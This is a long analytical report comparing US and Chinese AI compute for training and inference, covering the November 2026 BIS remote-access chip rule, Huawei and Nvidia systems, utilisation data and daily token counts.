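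The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption applies only to this part, so Microsoft could ship chips to its own site in Malaysia without a licence, but would still need one if the site was going to serve Alibaba above the threshold.

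The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

### What is still uncertain

The biggest unknown is how many licences BIS will grant. Case-by-case review could let most existing contracts continue or end nearly all of them. BIS may also find the rule unusually hard to interpret, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

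The penalty for existing data centres is also vague. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which threatens a cloud company that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips, but a small operator that already has all the chips it needs might keep its Chinese customer.

Chinese companies could also try to spread their work across many sites that each stay under the threshold. The rule counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and balance work as one system. These details could change, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and how the rule adds sites together. The firm also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments could be challenged.

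Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system. A regulator may find it hard to check whether a cluster rented for recommendations is also being used to train a language model.

Data centres inside the US appear to be another gap, because the licence requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, but not chips installed in the US. ChinaTalk's estimate includes some American data centres, though Southeast Asia contributes the most.

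### What Tencent and Alibaba told investors

Both companies reported earnings in the week the rule came out. They said Chinese chips could cushion their cloud businesses, but acknowledged that the rule could slow their work on new models.

*Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, saw no impact on its cloud business. He said the business mainly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would now take longer to train, and added, "It sets everyone back in China." Mitchell may be slightly too optimistic, because 中财网 reports that GPU rental helped drive Tencent's 35% growth in cloud revenue, and customers can use rented GPUs for training.

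ChinaTalk argued that delays in sending data between China and distant data centres probably rule out using remote compute for large-scale training. One of its readers replied that the delays don't prevent training, and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are more likely to. Lau's admission suggests that the reader is right about the delays, since losing access to compute abroad would hardly set back Tencent's training if Tencent could not train there.

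Alibaba expects cloud revenue to grow 30–45% in the fiscal year to March 2028, while the market had expected more than 50%, according to 中财网. It expects growth above 50% to return in calendar 2028 and has kept its target of $100 billion in external cloud revenue in 2030. Alibaba also warned that the rule could affect some of its data-centre expansion abroad and said it was still assessing the effects (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

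On training, Alibaba's message was less consistent. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it was too early to know how the rule would affect the company's Qwen models, but that Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models. Another executive said any delay would be short because those chips would fully support such training in the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba plans to begin mass production of its next chip, the V900, that quarter and to offer large V900 clusters commercially in the second quarter. It also plans to list its chip division in Hong Kong, which gives it a reason to sound confident about the chips.

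### Will the rule widen the gap?

BIS expects the rule to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, and the estimates support that for the next year or two. If Chinese companies lost all their remote compute, the ratio at the end of 2026 would rise from between 5 and 8 back to between 9 and 11. US AI companies are short of chips, so they would probably rent much of the capacity that Chinese customers gave up.

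Replacing the compute that Chinese firms use abroad with capacity in China would be slow. ChinaTalk's median estimate of 1.03 million H100e is more than Huawei's entire output for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000. Chinese companies would also need the replacement chips in addition to those they already planned to buy.

The opposing argument is that the rule will strengthen Chinese chipmakers. Lau predicts that US controls will "speed up" the domestic industry because every Chinese company will have to rely on it. Tencent's management said that all development work would now have to go into the domestic supply chain. The rule gives companies a reason to do the difficult work of training their best models on Huawei's or Alibaba's chips, which they had little reason to do when they could rent B200s in Malaysia. That work improves the software, which makes the chips more useful to later customers.

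But in 2026 Chinese chipmakers had enough customers and too little high-bandwidth memory. More demand will not increase the supply of memory in 2027, so at first it will probably raise prices for the same chips. Later, guaranteed orders could persuade manufacturers to build more memory and chip factories. Alibaba expects production of its chips to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028. Until then, a Chinese company that loses a cluster in Malaysia will struggle to replace it.

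## Estimate relative training capacity

If both sides used all their chips for training, the largest US companies could do roughly eight times as much training at the end of 2026 as all Chinese companies, including on machines rented abroad. But one developer trains each model, and the gap between leading developers was probably smaller, perhaps three to six times at the end of 2025. Chinese models trail the best US models by about seven months.

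### What a large training run needs

Rated compute helps with training only if a developer can put enough of it in one cluster, with fast links, reliable hardware, and software that keeps the chips busy. Slow links leave chips idle until results arrive from other chips, and one broken chip can stop the whole run. Blablová and Rahman argued in 2025 that China's own chips were spread too thinly over dozens of developers to train leading models.

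The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the US lab Reflection, shows how much failures slow training. Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s for 21.9 days and recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours. The run usually resumed within ten minutes but took about an hour to get back to nearly full speed, and 19 times it crashed again before then. Only 77% of the time went into steps that counted towards the final model. The other 23% includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other work. Fixes raised the share to 92% for the last few days.

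Slower chips make this problem worse. Reflection's cluster had about 14,000 H100e, and matching it would take about 18,000 Ascend 910Cs, three times as many chips as Reflection used. If each failed as often as a GB300, the run would stop about every hour and a half, and hour-long restarts would use up most of the time.

Training capacity also depends on software. Reflection cut the time for each step by 10% by replacing one small routine that had been delaying communication between chips. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which has been refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much younger, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training code to CANN.

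### What Huawei's larger systems make up for

Huawei compensates for slower chips partly by linking more of them. The table compares its systems with Nvidia's standard rack, using link speeds from Epoch AI.

| System | Chips | Rated compute (H100e) | Link speed per chip (terabytes a second) | Full speed between any two chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (GB300) | 72 | 180 | 0.9 | Yes |
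| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 290 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD (due late 2026) | 8,192 | 4,100 | 1.0 | No |

CloudMatrix chips have less than half the link speed of a GB300 but under a third of the compute, so they have about 50% more link speed per H100e. Nvidia's link speed also drops sharply outside the rack, ninefold by Epoch AI's estimate and eighteenfold in Reflection's cluster. A larger system keeps more of the traffic on the fast links.

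This helps most with mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many specialised parts, called experts. Spreading the experts over more chips gives the model more memory and reduces the work each chip does. The messages between experts are tiny, so link speed matters less than usual.

The 8,192-chip system is harder to judge because its 1.0 terabytes a second is only the rate at which each chip can send data into a shared network. Huawei arranges the chips in racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and data travelling between distant chips may pass through congested links. Good software can keep most traffic local, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

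Linking chips doesn't make them faster. About 1,600 GB300s have the same rated compute as all 8,192 chips in the Huawei system, which also has far more cables and optical parts that can fail.

### Measured utilisation

When technical papers report utilisation in training, they usually count only the arithmetic the model needs as useful work. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) and the Beam report give these figures:

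| Training | Model size (parameters) | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, before tuning | 718 billion | about 4,000 Ascends | 18.9% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, after tuning | 718 billion | about 6,000 Ascends | 30.0% |
| Beam, steady running | 501 billion | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |
| Beam, average including slow restarts | 501 billion | 6,144 GB300s | 18% |
| Beam, later training on long texts | 501 billion | – | 7.7–13.7% |

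The Ascends' higher percentages don't make them better training chips. Pangu's designers simulated about 10,000 versions of the model and chose one that suited the hardware. The chip they modelled, the Ascend 910B, has about a sixth of the GB300's 16-bit speed, so it loses fewer potential calculations during a given delay. At face value, the percentages mean that each GB300 still did about four times as much useful work as each Ascend. The two teams may also count the work differently.

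None of these percentages includes time lost to failures. The usual estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is six operations for each active parameter and each token, a short piece of text. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens:

**6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

At full rated speed, the cluster would have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 21.9 days. It therefore delivered about 13% of its rated compute, close to the 14% from multiplying 18% by the 77% of time that counted.

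Tests of single chips are also ambiguous. According to Blablová and Rahman, H100s reach 71–76% of their rated speed on large multiplications, and DeepSeek found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. If DeepSeek meant 60% of the H100's rated speed, the 910C reaches 79% of its own rating. If it meant 60% of the measured speed, the 910C reaches about 58%.

### The record of training on Chinese chips

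DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips is the best-known failure. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Training on Chinese chips had been rare until then. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware.

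Chinese chips' record in training improved a lot in 2026. Post-training, which refines a finished model, was an early success because it needs fewer chips. In June, a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of a DeepSeek-V4 model on Ascends using two sets of software tools. But Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

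Pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is a harder test. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) found that a growing number of Chinese labs were trying to move earlier stages like this onto domestic chips. Two weeks later, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model pre-trained entirely on domestic chips. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* that the model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks.

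*Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that Meituan didn't name its chip supplier but said it used Huawei's communication software. The company described clusters of "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods". At 384 chips each, even 10,000 superpods would need more Ascend chips than Huawei has made, so Meituan presumably meant tens of thousands of chips.

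In October, iFlytek followed with Spark-X2.6, a 293-billion-parameter model built on domestic computing infrastructure, according to *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (Zhang, 2026). China Telecom also pre-trained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to about 6,200 H100s (*TeleChat to Xing4*, 2026).

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that the company was using chips from its subsidiary T-Head to train its next Qwen model (TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026)). The reports of his remarks don't specify how many chips are involved or whether they handle every stage. Alibaba had said in September that Qwen 4 was in training and that later versions would have 5–10 trillion parameters (LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026)), which will require much larger clusters.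 *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026) reports that one cluster could hold up to 500,000 V900s, which are due in early 2027.

Chinese chips can therefore train large models, which was in doubt after DeepSeek's failure. It is less clear how many abandoned runs and how much engineering time this takes, because companies rarely publicise either. Epoch AI notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

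### Correct the ratio for utilisation

The correction should apply only to Chinese-made chips, because the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use run the same software as everyone else's. If we take the middle of the earlier estimates, mainland China has about 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2026, of which roughly 2.15 million is Chinese-made. Remote compute adds about 1 million if it hasn't grown since 2025. The US hyperscalers have about 34 million.

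The table tries four values for how well Chinese-made chips perform relative to their ratings, compared with Nvidia's.

| Basis | Relative utilisation of Chinese-made chips | US-to-China ratio, mainland only | Ratio including remote compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures taken literally (30% against 21%) | 1.43 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| No difference | 1.00 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Single-chip tests, less favourable reading | 0.79 | 11.0 | 8.3 |
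| Untuned against tuned Ascends (18.9% against 30%) | 0.63 | 12.4 | 9.0 |

The third row is the most reasonable central estimate. Pangu shows that an expert team can get good utilisation from Ascends, but most developers don't know the chips as well as Huawei does. The fourth row assumes that every Chinese developer uses Huawei's untuned software, which looks too pessimistic after the successes of 2026.

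Multiplying the whole ratio by the difference in utilisation would overcorrect, because it would also apply the correction to the Nvidia chips that make up more than half of the Chinese total. In the last row, it would raise the ratio from 7.4 to nearly 12 instead of 9.0.

### Compare single developers

A country's compute can be used to train a model only if one developer controls enough of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading US lab was using at the end of 2025, including rented machines.

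| US lab | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is among the most certain because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 GW of power. DeepMind's is much less certain because its share of Google's compute has to be estimated. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates DeepMind's share at slightly under half.

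There is no comparable breakdown for Chinese companies, which together used about 3 million H100e. If one of the largest had a fifth of that, or 600,000 H100e, OpenAI would have had about three times as much. But a company such as ByteDance or Alibaba also has to serve its apps and cloud customers. If half of its compute went to its AI lab, OpenAI would have had nearly six times as much as that lab.

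Smaller Chinese labs have far less compute. DeepSeek's reported order for 160,000 Ascend 950DTs equals about 81,000 H100e, less than 5% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even Huawei's entire 2026 output, 880,000 H100e, would provide less compute than Anthropic was using a year earlier.

The US labs are also growing faster than the industry. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their compute in 2026. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e by the end of the year, more than all Chinese companies combined would have even if their remote compute more than doubled. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, as much as the AI lab in the example above.

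### Final runs and experiments

Most of a lab's research compute goes to experiments rather than the runs that produce its finished models. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. Labs need these experiments to find out which designs and data work before they commit thousands of chips to a final run.

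A Chinese developer can partly close the gap in final training runs by concentrating its chips on one model, but it then has fewer left for testing ideas. Comparing only finished models therefore understates the US advantage.

Most developers of the largest recent models haven't published their training compute. A rough estimate is possible for two large Chinese models whose sizes are public, assuming they trained on as many tokens as Beam. Epoch AI has little data on closed US models since early 2025, so the US figure below is an estimate of capacity. It assumes that OpenAI used a quarter of its end-of-2025 research compute for one 90-day run and, like Reflection, got 13% of the rated speed.

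| Run | Active parameters | Estimated operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (Reflection, US) | 23.4 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Published size and tokens |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 95 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Published size, assumed tokens |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | 104 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Published size, assumed tokens |
| Possible OpenAI run | – | 2 × 10²⁶ | Capacity only |

On these assumptions, OpenAI could use about 15 times as much compute in one final training run as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K3. The true ratio could easily be half or double that, because the token counts and the quarter share are guesses.

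These estimates also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks of this, twice the chip time of pre-training. About four-fifths of those chips generated the model's attempts, and the rest updated the model. Generating attempts is inference, which often depends on memory bandwidth, so the H100e ratio may overstate the US lead in this part of training.

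### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Chinese models lag the leading US ones by about seven months, according to an Epoch AI comparison cited in *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) by BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute. That lag is measured in time, so its size can't be compared directly with an eightfold gap in compute.

Epoch AI finds that the compute used in leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, seven months of growth multiplies compute by only 2.2 to 2.6. Better methods shorten the lag further by reducing the compute needed to match an older model. The table assumes that compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Its last column also assumes that methods available to both sides cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year (an illustrative figure).

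| US lead in training compute | Expected lag from compute growth alone | Expected lag with shared improvements in methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 months | 5 months |
| 6 times | 14 months | 8 months |
| 8 times | 17 months | 10 months |

A seven-month lag is therefore about what one would expect if the leading US developers had three to six times as much compute and Chinese developers had equally good methods. It doesn't show that compute is unimportant, or that Chinese developers are several times more efficient.

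Published research helps methods spread, including from China to the US. Huawei's engineers studied DeepSeek's published technique for hiding communication delays and then designed an alternative that needed less memory. In the US, Reflection borrowed a method from DeepSeek for handling long web searches.

Chinese developers themselves tend to give efficiency as the explanation. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said redesigning everything from the model to the hardware had made its new M4 model 55 times as efficient as two months earlier. Yet he gave M4 only 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint. The results that Reflection collected are stronger evidence. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, while Kimi K3 scored 68.0%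 with more than six times as many active parameters. A model with fewer active parameters usually takes less compute to train and run.

Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Reflection used a version of it to merge several specialised copies of Beam into one model, comparing each copy's full set of probabilities for the next token with the merged model's. A rival using a closed US model usually gets only its text, so the rival's model learns less from each answer. Training on that text could still save a Chinese lab a lot of experimentation, but outsiders can't tell how much without knowing what is in the lab's training data.

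Chinese developers' focus seems to explain some of the rest. BOFIT says they have concentrated on efficient computation and on attracting users, while US companies have invested heavily in large data centres. A narrow effort can raise some scores without raising others. For GLM-5.3, Zhipu kept GLM-5.2's base model and credited the improvement mainly to post-training, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). In Reflection's table, the score on DeepSWE rose from 44.0% to 61.0%, but the score on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, fell from 20.9% to 19.1%. Chinese developers could therefore lag by more than the seven-month average in subjects they haven't prioritised.

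## Estimate relative inference capacity

The US lead is smaller in inference than in training. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip produces text. At the end of 2026, the largest US companies will have about 4.5 times as much memory bandwidth as all Chinese companies, counting machines rented abroad, and about 7.4 times as much rated compute. Inference needs both, so the ratio for most work should fall between these two figures, before any allowance for weaker Chinese software.

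### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model reads the prompt. The chip loads each weight from memory once and applies it to all the prompt's tokens together, so a long prompt needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte read. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token. It also reads the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from the text so far, which grows with the conversation.

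Tencent's Hy4 flash shows how differently the same chip performs in the two stages. The model has 224 billion parameters but uses 12 billion for each token, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). Each active parameter takes about two operations per token and, at 8 bits, one byte of memory. Each token therefore requires about 24 billion operations and, for a single user, reading 12 gigabytes from memory. Dividing the rated speeds given earlier by the first number and the bandwidths by the second gives each stage's maximum tokens per second.

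| Chip | Prefill ceiling (tokens a second) | Decode ceiling for one user (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 208,000 | 667 |
| Nvidia H100 | 82,000 | 279 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 41,700 | 333 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 41,700 | 133 |
| Nvidia H20 | 12,300 | 333 |

No real system reaches these speeds, and an operator would have to spread the model over several chips to fit it in memory, but the figures are still useful for comparing chips. The 950DT runs prefill at only about half the H100's speed but, like the H20, runs decode 19% faster.

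The H20's advantage shrinks as it serves more users at once. If every token used all of the model's weights, the H100 would overtake the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. A mixture-of-experts model such as Hy4 flash uses only about a nineteenth of its weights for each token, which raises the crossover to roughly 800 users. Long conversations raise it further because the chip must read a separate KV cache for each user.

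Huawei sells separate chips for the two stages mainly because it has little HBM. Epoch AI explains that the 950PR and 950DT contain the same processor, but only the 950DT gets HBM. An operator can process prompts on 950PRs and pass the results to 950DTs, which generate the answers. At the September prices, a 950PR has the same prefill ceiling as a 950DT at about a third of the price. Epoch AI suspects that US labs may divide the work in a similar way, using Nvidia's cheaper RTX Pro 6000 for prompts.

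### The comparison in memory bandwidth

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia's 2026 output would provide nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei's but 71 times as much memory bandwidth. The bandwidth gap is smaller because the two companies get almost the same bandwidth from each gigabyte of memory.

Those figures cover only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei is expected to make. Adding the chips with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory gives:

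**(750,000 × 1.6) + (430,000 × 3.2) + (320,000 × 4.0) = 3.86 million terabytes a second**

That equals the bandwidth of 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply about 20 million for Nvidia, so the ratio of Nvidia to Huawei is about 18 in bandwidth, compared with 26 in compute. Huawei will find it hard to maintain even that ratio, because 910Cs with stockpiled or previously smuggled memory supply more than a third of the bandwidth and the stockpile is running out.

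The installed fleet looks better for China than new production does, because Chinese companies bought so many H20s. The next table estimates mainland China's fleet at the end of 2026. It assumes that Huawei's older chips and other Chinese makers' chips have the same ratio of bandwidth to compute as the 910C, and that foreign chips other than the H20 and H200 have the same ratio as the H100.

| Chips in mainland China | Compute (million H100e) | Bandwidth (million H100s) |
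|---|---|---|
| H20s | 0.22 | 1.79 |
| Huawei, made before 2026 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Huawei, made in 2026 | 0.88 | 1.15 |
| Other Chinese makers | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Other foreign chips, including smuggled ones | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| Total | 3.56 | 5.74 |

The H20s provide 6% of the compute and 31% of the bandwidth. Chinese companies can therefore use all of them to generate answers and lose very little training capacity.

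The US hyperscalers will have about 34 million H100e. Nvidia's 2026 chips have about 0.9 H100s' worth of bandwidth for each H100e, and applying that to the whole US fleet gives 30.6 million:

**30.6 million ÷ 5.74 million = 5.3**

Adding about 1 million H100s' worth of remote compute to the Chinese side lowers the ratio to 4.5. The ratio would be higher if remote compute shrank under the November rule, and lower if it grew during 2026.

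Memory bandwidth doesn't help with prefill or remove the chip shortage. China's position also won't necessarily improve as Huawei gets more HBM, because Nvidia's Rubin has 5.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT.

### What software does to serving speed

The serving program, which schedules users' requests, can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements of Nvidia's GB300 rack at about 35 tokens a second per user. vLLM produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip, while SGLang produced 9,228 on the same hardware. That 4.8-fold difference is slightly larger than the US lead in bandwidth.

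Software also improves quickly. At an Alibaba Cloud event, PyTorch Foundation head Mark Collier described a DeepSeek case in which engineers nearly tripled throughput on the same hardware and cut the cost per token by 60% in six months, according to 赵 in *阿里云WAIC论坛*. 中财网 reports that Tencent told investors its computing efficiency had multiplied over the past year.

Huawei's less mature software probably widens the real gap, and Epoch AI considers results from production workloads too limited to show that Huawei's large linked systems make up for weaker chips. If Chinese-made chips reached 79% of Nvidia's utilisation, the central figure used above for training, the bandwidth ratio would rise from 4.5 to 4.9. But that percentage comes from training and single-chip tests, and the figure for serving could be higher or lower.

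### Tokens processed per day

Companies increasingly publish the number of tokens their models process, which looks like a direct measure of inference.

| Count | Tokens a day | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | about 105 trillion | May 2026 |
| Google, developers' API only | 27 trillion | May 2026 |
| Google, developers' API only | nearly 46 trillion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| ByteDance, Doubao models | over 180 trillion | June 2026 |
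| Tencent, WorkBuddy | over 100 trillion | Early November 2026 |
| Tencent, Hy4 models (one-day record) | over 100 trillion | Announced 2 December 2026 |
| China, official total | 140 trillion | March 2026 |
| China, official total | over 500 trillion | June 2026 |

The May figures for Google are converted from the monthly and per-minute totals in Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). The later Google figure comes from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) and covers only Google's developer API. ByteDance's count comes from 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). The count for WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI assistant for office work, comes from 杨's *腾讯 WorkBuddy 日活跃用户数超 1000 万* (2026), and the Hy4 record comes from 钛媒体's *腾讯混元 Hy4 单日 Tokens 调用破 100 万亿*. WorkBuddy runs on Hy4 models, so the two Tencent counts probably overlap and shouldn't be added together. Alibaba is missing because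 it measured AI by revenue in its November results, as 饶 describes them.

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than all Chinese companies combined used at home and abroad. Yet the table, taken literally, puts ByteDance in June 70% ahead of Google in May.

Part of the problem is that China's official token counts may use different definitions. The official total rose from 140 trillion tokens a day in March (TechNode, *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion*, 2026) to more than 500 trillion in June (TechNode, *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows*, 2026). Doubao's usage grew a little over tenfold in a year, and at that pace the official total would have reached only about 250 trillion by June.

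The difference between a company's total token volume and what it sells is even larger. 证券时报 reports that models on China's public clouds processed 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025. ByteDance's cloud division had 49.5% of that, an average of 2.6 trillion a day. ByteDance as a whole processed up to 18 trillion a day in mid-2025, so most of its tokens presumably came from its own apps and other uses outside the public-cloud count.

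### Why a token is a poor unit

A token can require very different amounts of work. Suppose one company processes 100 trillion tokens a day with Hy4 flash, and another processes the same number with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters:

**Hy4 flash: 2 × 12 billion × 100 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day**

**Kimi K3: 2 × 104 billion × 100 trillion = 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations a day**

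The first company would need about 14,000 H100s running at full rated speed, and the second about 122,000. At 20% utilisation (an illustrative figure), they would need 70,000 and 608,000. The token counts are identical, but the second company's workload requires almost nine times as much compute. The first company's 70,000 H100s are equivalent to only 8% of the compute Huawei will produce in 2026.

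Even these figures overstate the computation, because an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, receives the earlier instructions, files and results again at each step. The operator can keep the KV cache for that text and skip most of the arithmetic. WorkBuddy's 100 trillion tokens a day come to about 10 million for each of its 10 million users, far more than a person could read or write.

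ByteDance's prices suggest that most of its coding and agent traffic is repeated text. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million tokens of new input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output. 张 reports in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线* that coding and agent work costs an average of 1.96 yuan per million tokens. If that average is total charges at list prices divided by total tokens, at least 84% of the tokens must be cached input and at most 2.6% can be output. A company with many agent users can therefore report a very large number of tokens while generating relatively few.

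Estimates that convert tokens into chips have the same problems. ChinaTalk's workload-based estimate of 2.8 million H100e assumes that one H100e handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour for business customers. At that rate, 500 trillion tokens a day would need 26 million H100e, more than the world had at the end of 2025. The estimate is also inconsistent about the rate. It allots about 1,000 H100e to 300 million casual users, who would need nearly 16,000 at the business rate.

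Growth in token counts is more informative than their level. Doubao's daily token count rose more than tenfold in a year, while compute in mainland China is growing by roughly three-quarters in 2026. Most of the token growth probably came from using less compute per token, through smaller models, better software and more cached text, though ByteDance may also have bought more than its share of chips or moved chips from other work.

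### Signs of shortage and signs of spare capacity

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in May that "almost no card in Alibaba's servers is idle", according to GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026). Six months earlier he had warned that even the fastest possible deployment couldn't meet demand. Wu was explaining why Alibaba might spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had announced, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But rising chip prices and the unfilled requests for H100 clusters described earlier support his claim.

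When Tencent added the full-size Hy4 to WorkBuddy in November, many users exhausted their quotas on the first day, and Tencent then raised capacity tenfold, IT168 reports. This is ambiguous evidence of a chip shortage. The quotas suggest that Tencent was rationing the model, but it probably had spare chips to expand so fast, unless it took them from other work or had started with very few. Tencent also said that it had assigned more compute to renting out chips and selling access to models, which suggests that its own products were not using all of its compute.

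Tencent's claim that it needs surprisingly few Chinese chips for inference is hard to check, because the remarks 中财网 quotes include no chip count. The claim is mainly about Hy4 flash and other efficient "Flash" models. The worked example above makes it plausible for those models but provides little evidence about the full-size Hy4.

The idle data centres in western China don't contradict Wu either, because the hyperscalers don't necessarily own them. ChinaTalk's assumption that only 20% of China's chips are active isn't evidence of a surplus, since it also counts chips that nobody has installed yet. Alibaba could also have no unassigned cards and still have low utilisation, because a card can count as "in use" while it spends much of its time waiting for memory or the next request.

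ChinaTalk concludes that China may have ample compute for inference while its best chips, which are needed for training, remain scarce. This conclusion fits the evidence for small models, but it is too optimistic for inference as a whole because the underlying estimate predates the surge in agents.

### What a smaller fleet can and cannot serve

Chinese companies serve huge numbers of users with fewer chips largely by sending ordinary requests to small models. IT168 reports that in Tencent's internal tests, a task cost a twentieth as much on Hy4 flash as on Hy4. If cost is roughly proportional to chip time, the hardware that completes 1 million tasks a day on Hy4 could complete about 20 million on Hy4 flash.

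Low prices can steer customers towards requests that take less compute to serve, though they don't make chips faster. ByteDance's 80% discount for cached input encourages developers to write software that reuses text. A cheap small model likewise draws routine work away from the expensive one. ByteDance says Doubao 2.1 Pro costs nearly 80% less to use than Anthropic's frontier model. Because the companies have different models and profit margins, that difference doesn't imply a fivefold advantage in efficiency.

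Some low prices also depend on subsidies. Alibaba's AI lab and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, and the company partly attributed the loss to rising inference costs for its Qwen app, according to 饶. Subsidies attract users, and serving them takes more chips.

Small models can't replace large ones in the hardest work, such as long programming or research tasks. If Tencent's customers moved just a tenth of their Hy4 flash tasks to Hy4, the total cost would almost triple:

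**(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 20) = 2.9**

Very large models also need a lot of memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes. Storing one copy would take 21 of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and users' KV caches would need more memory.

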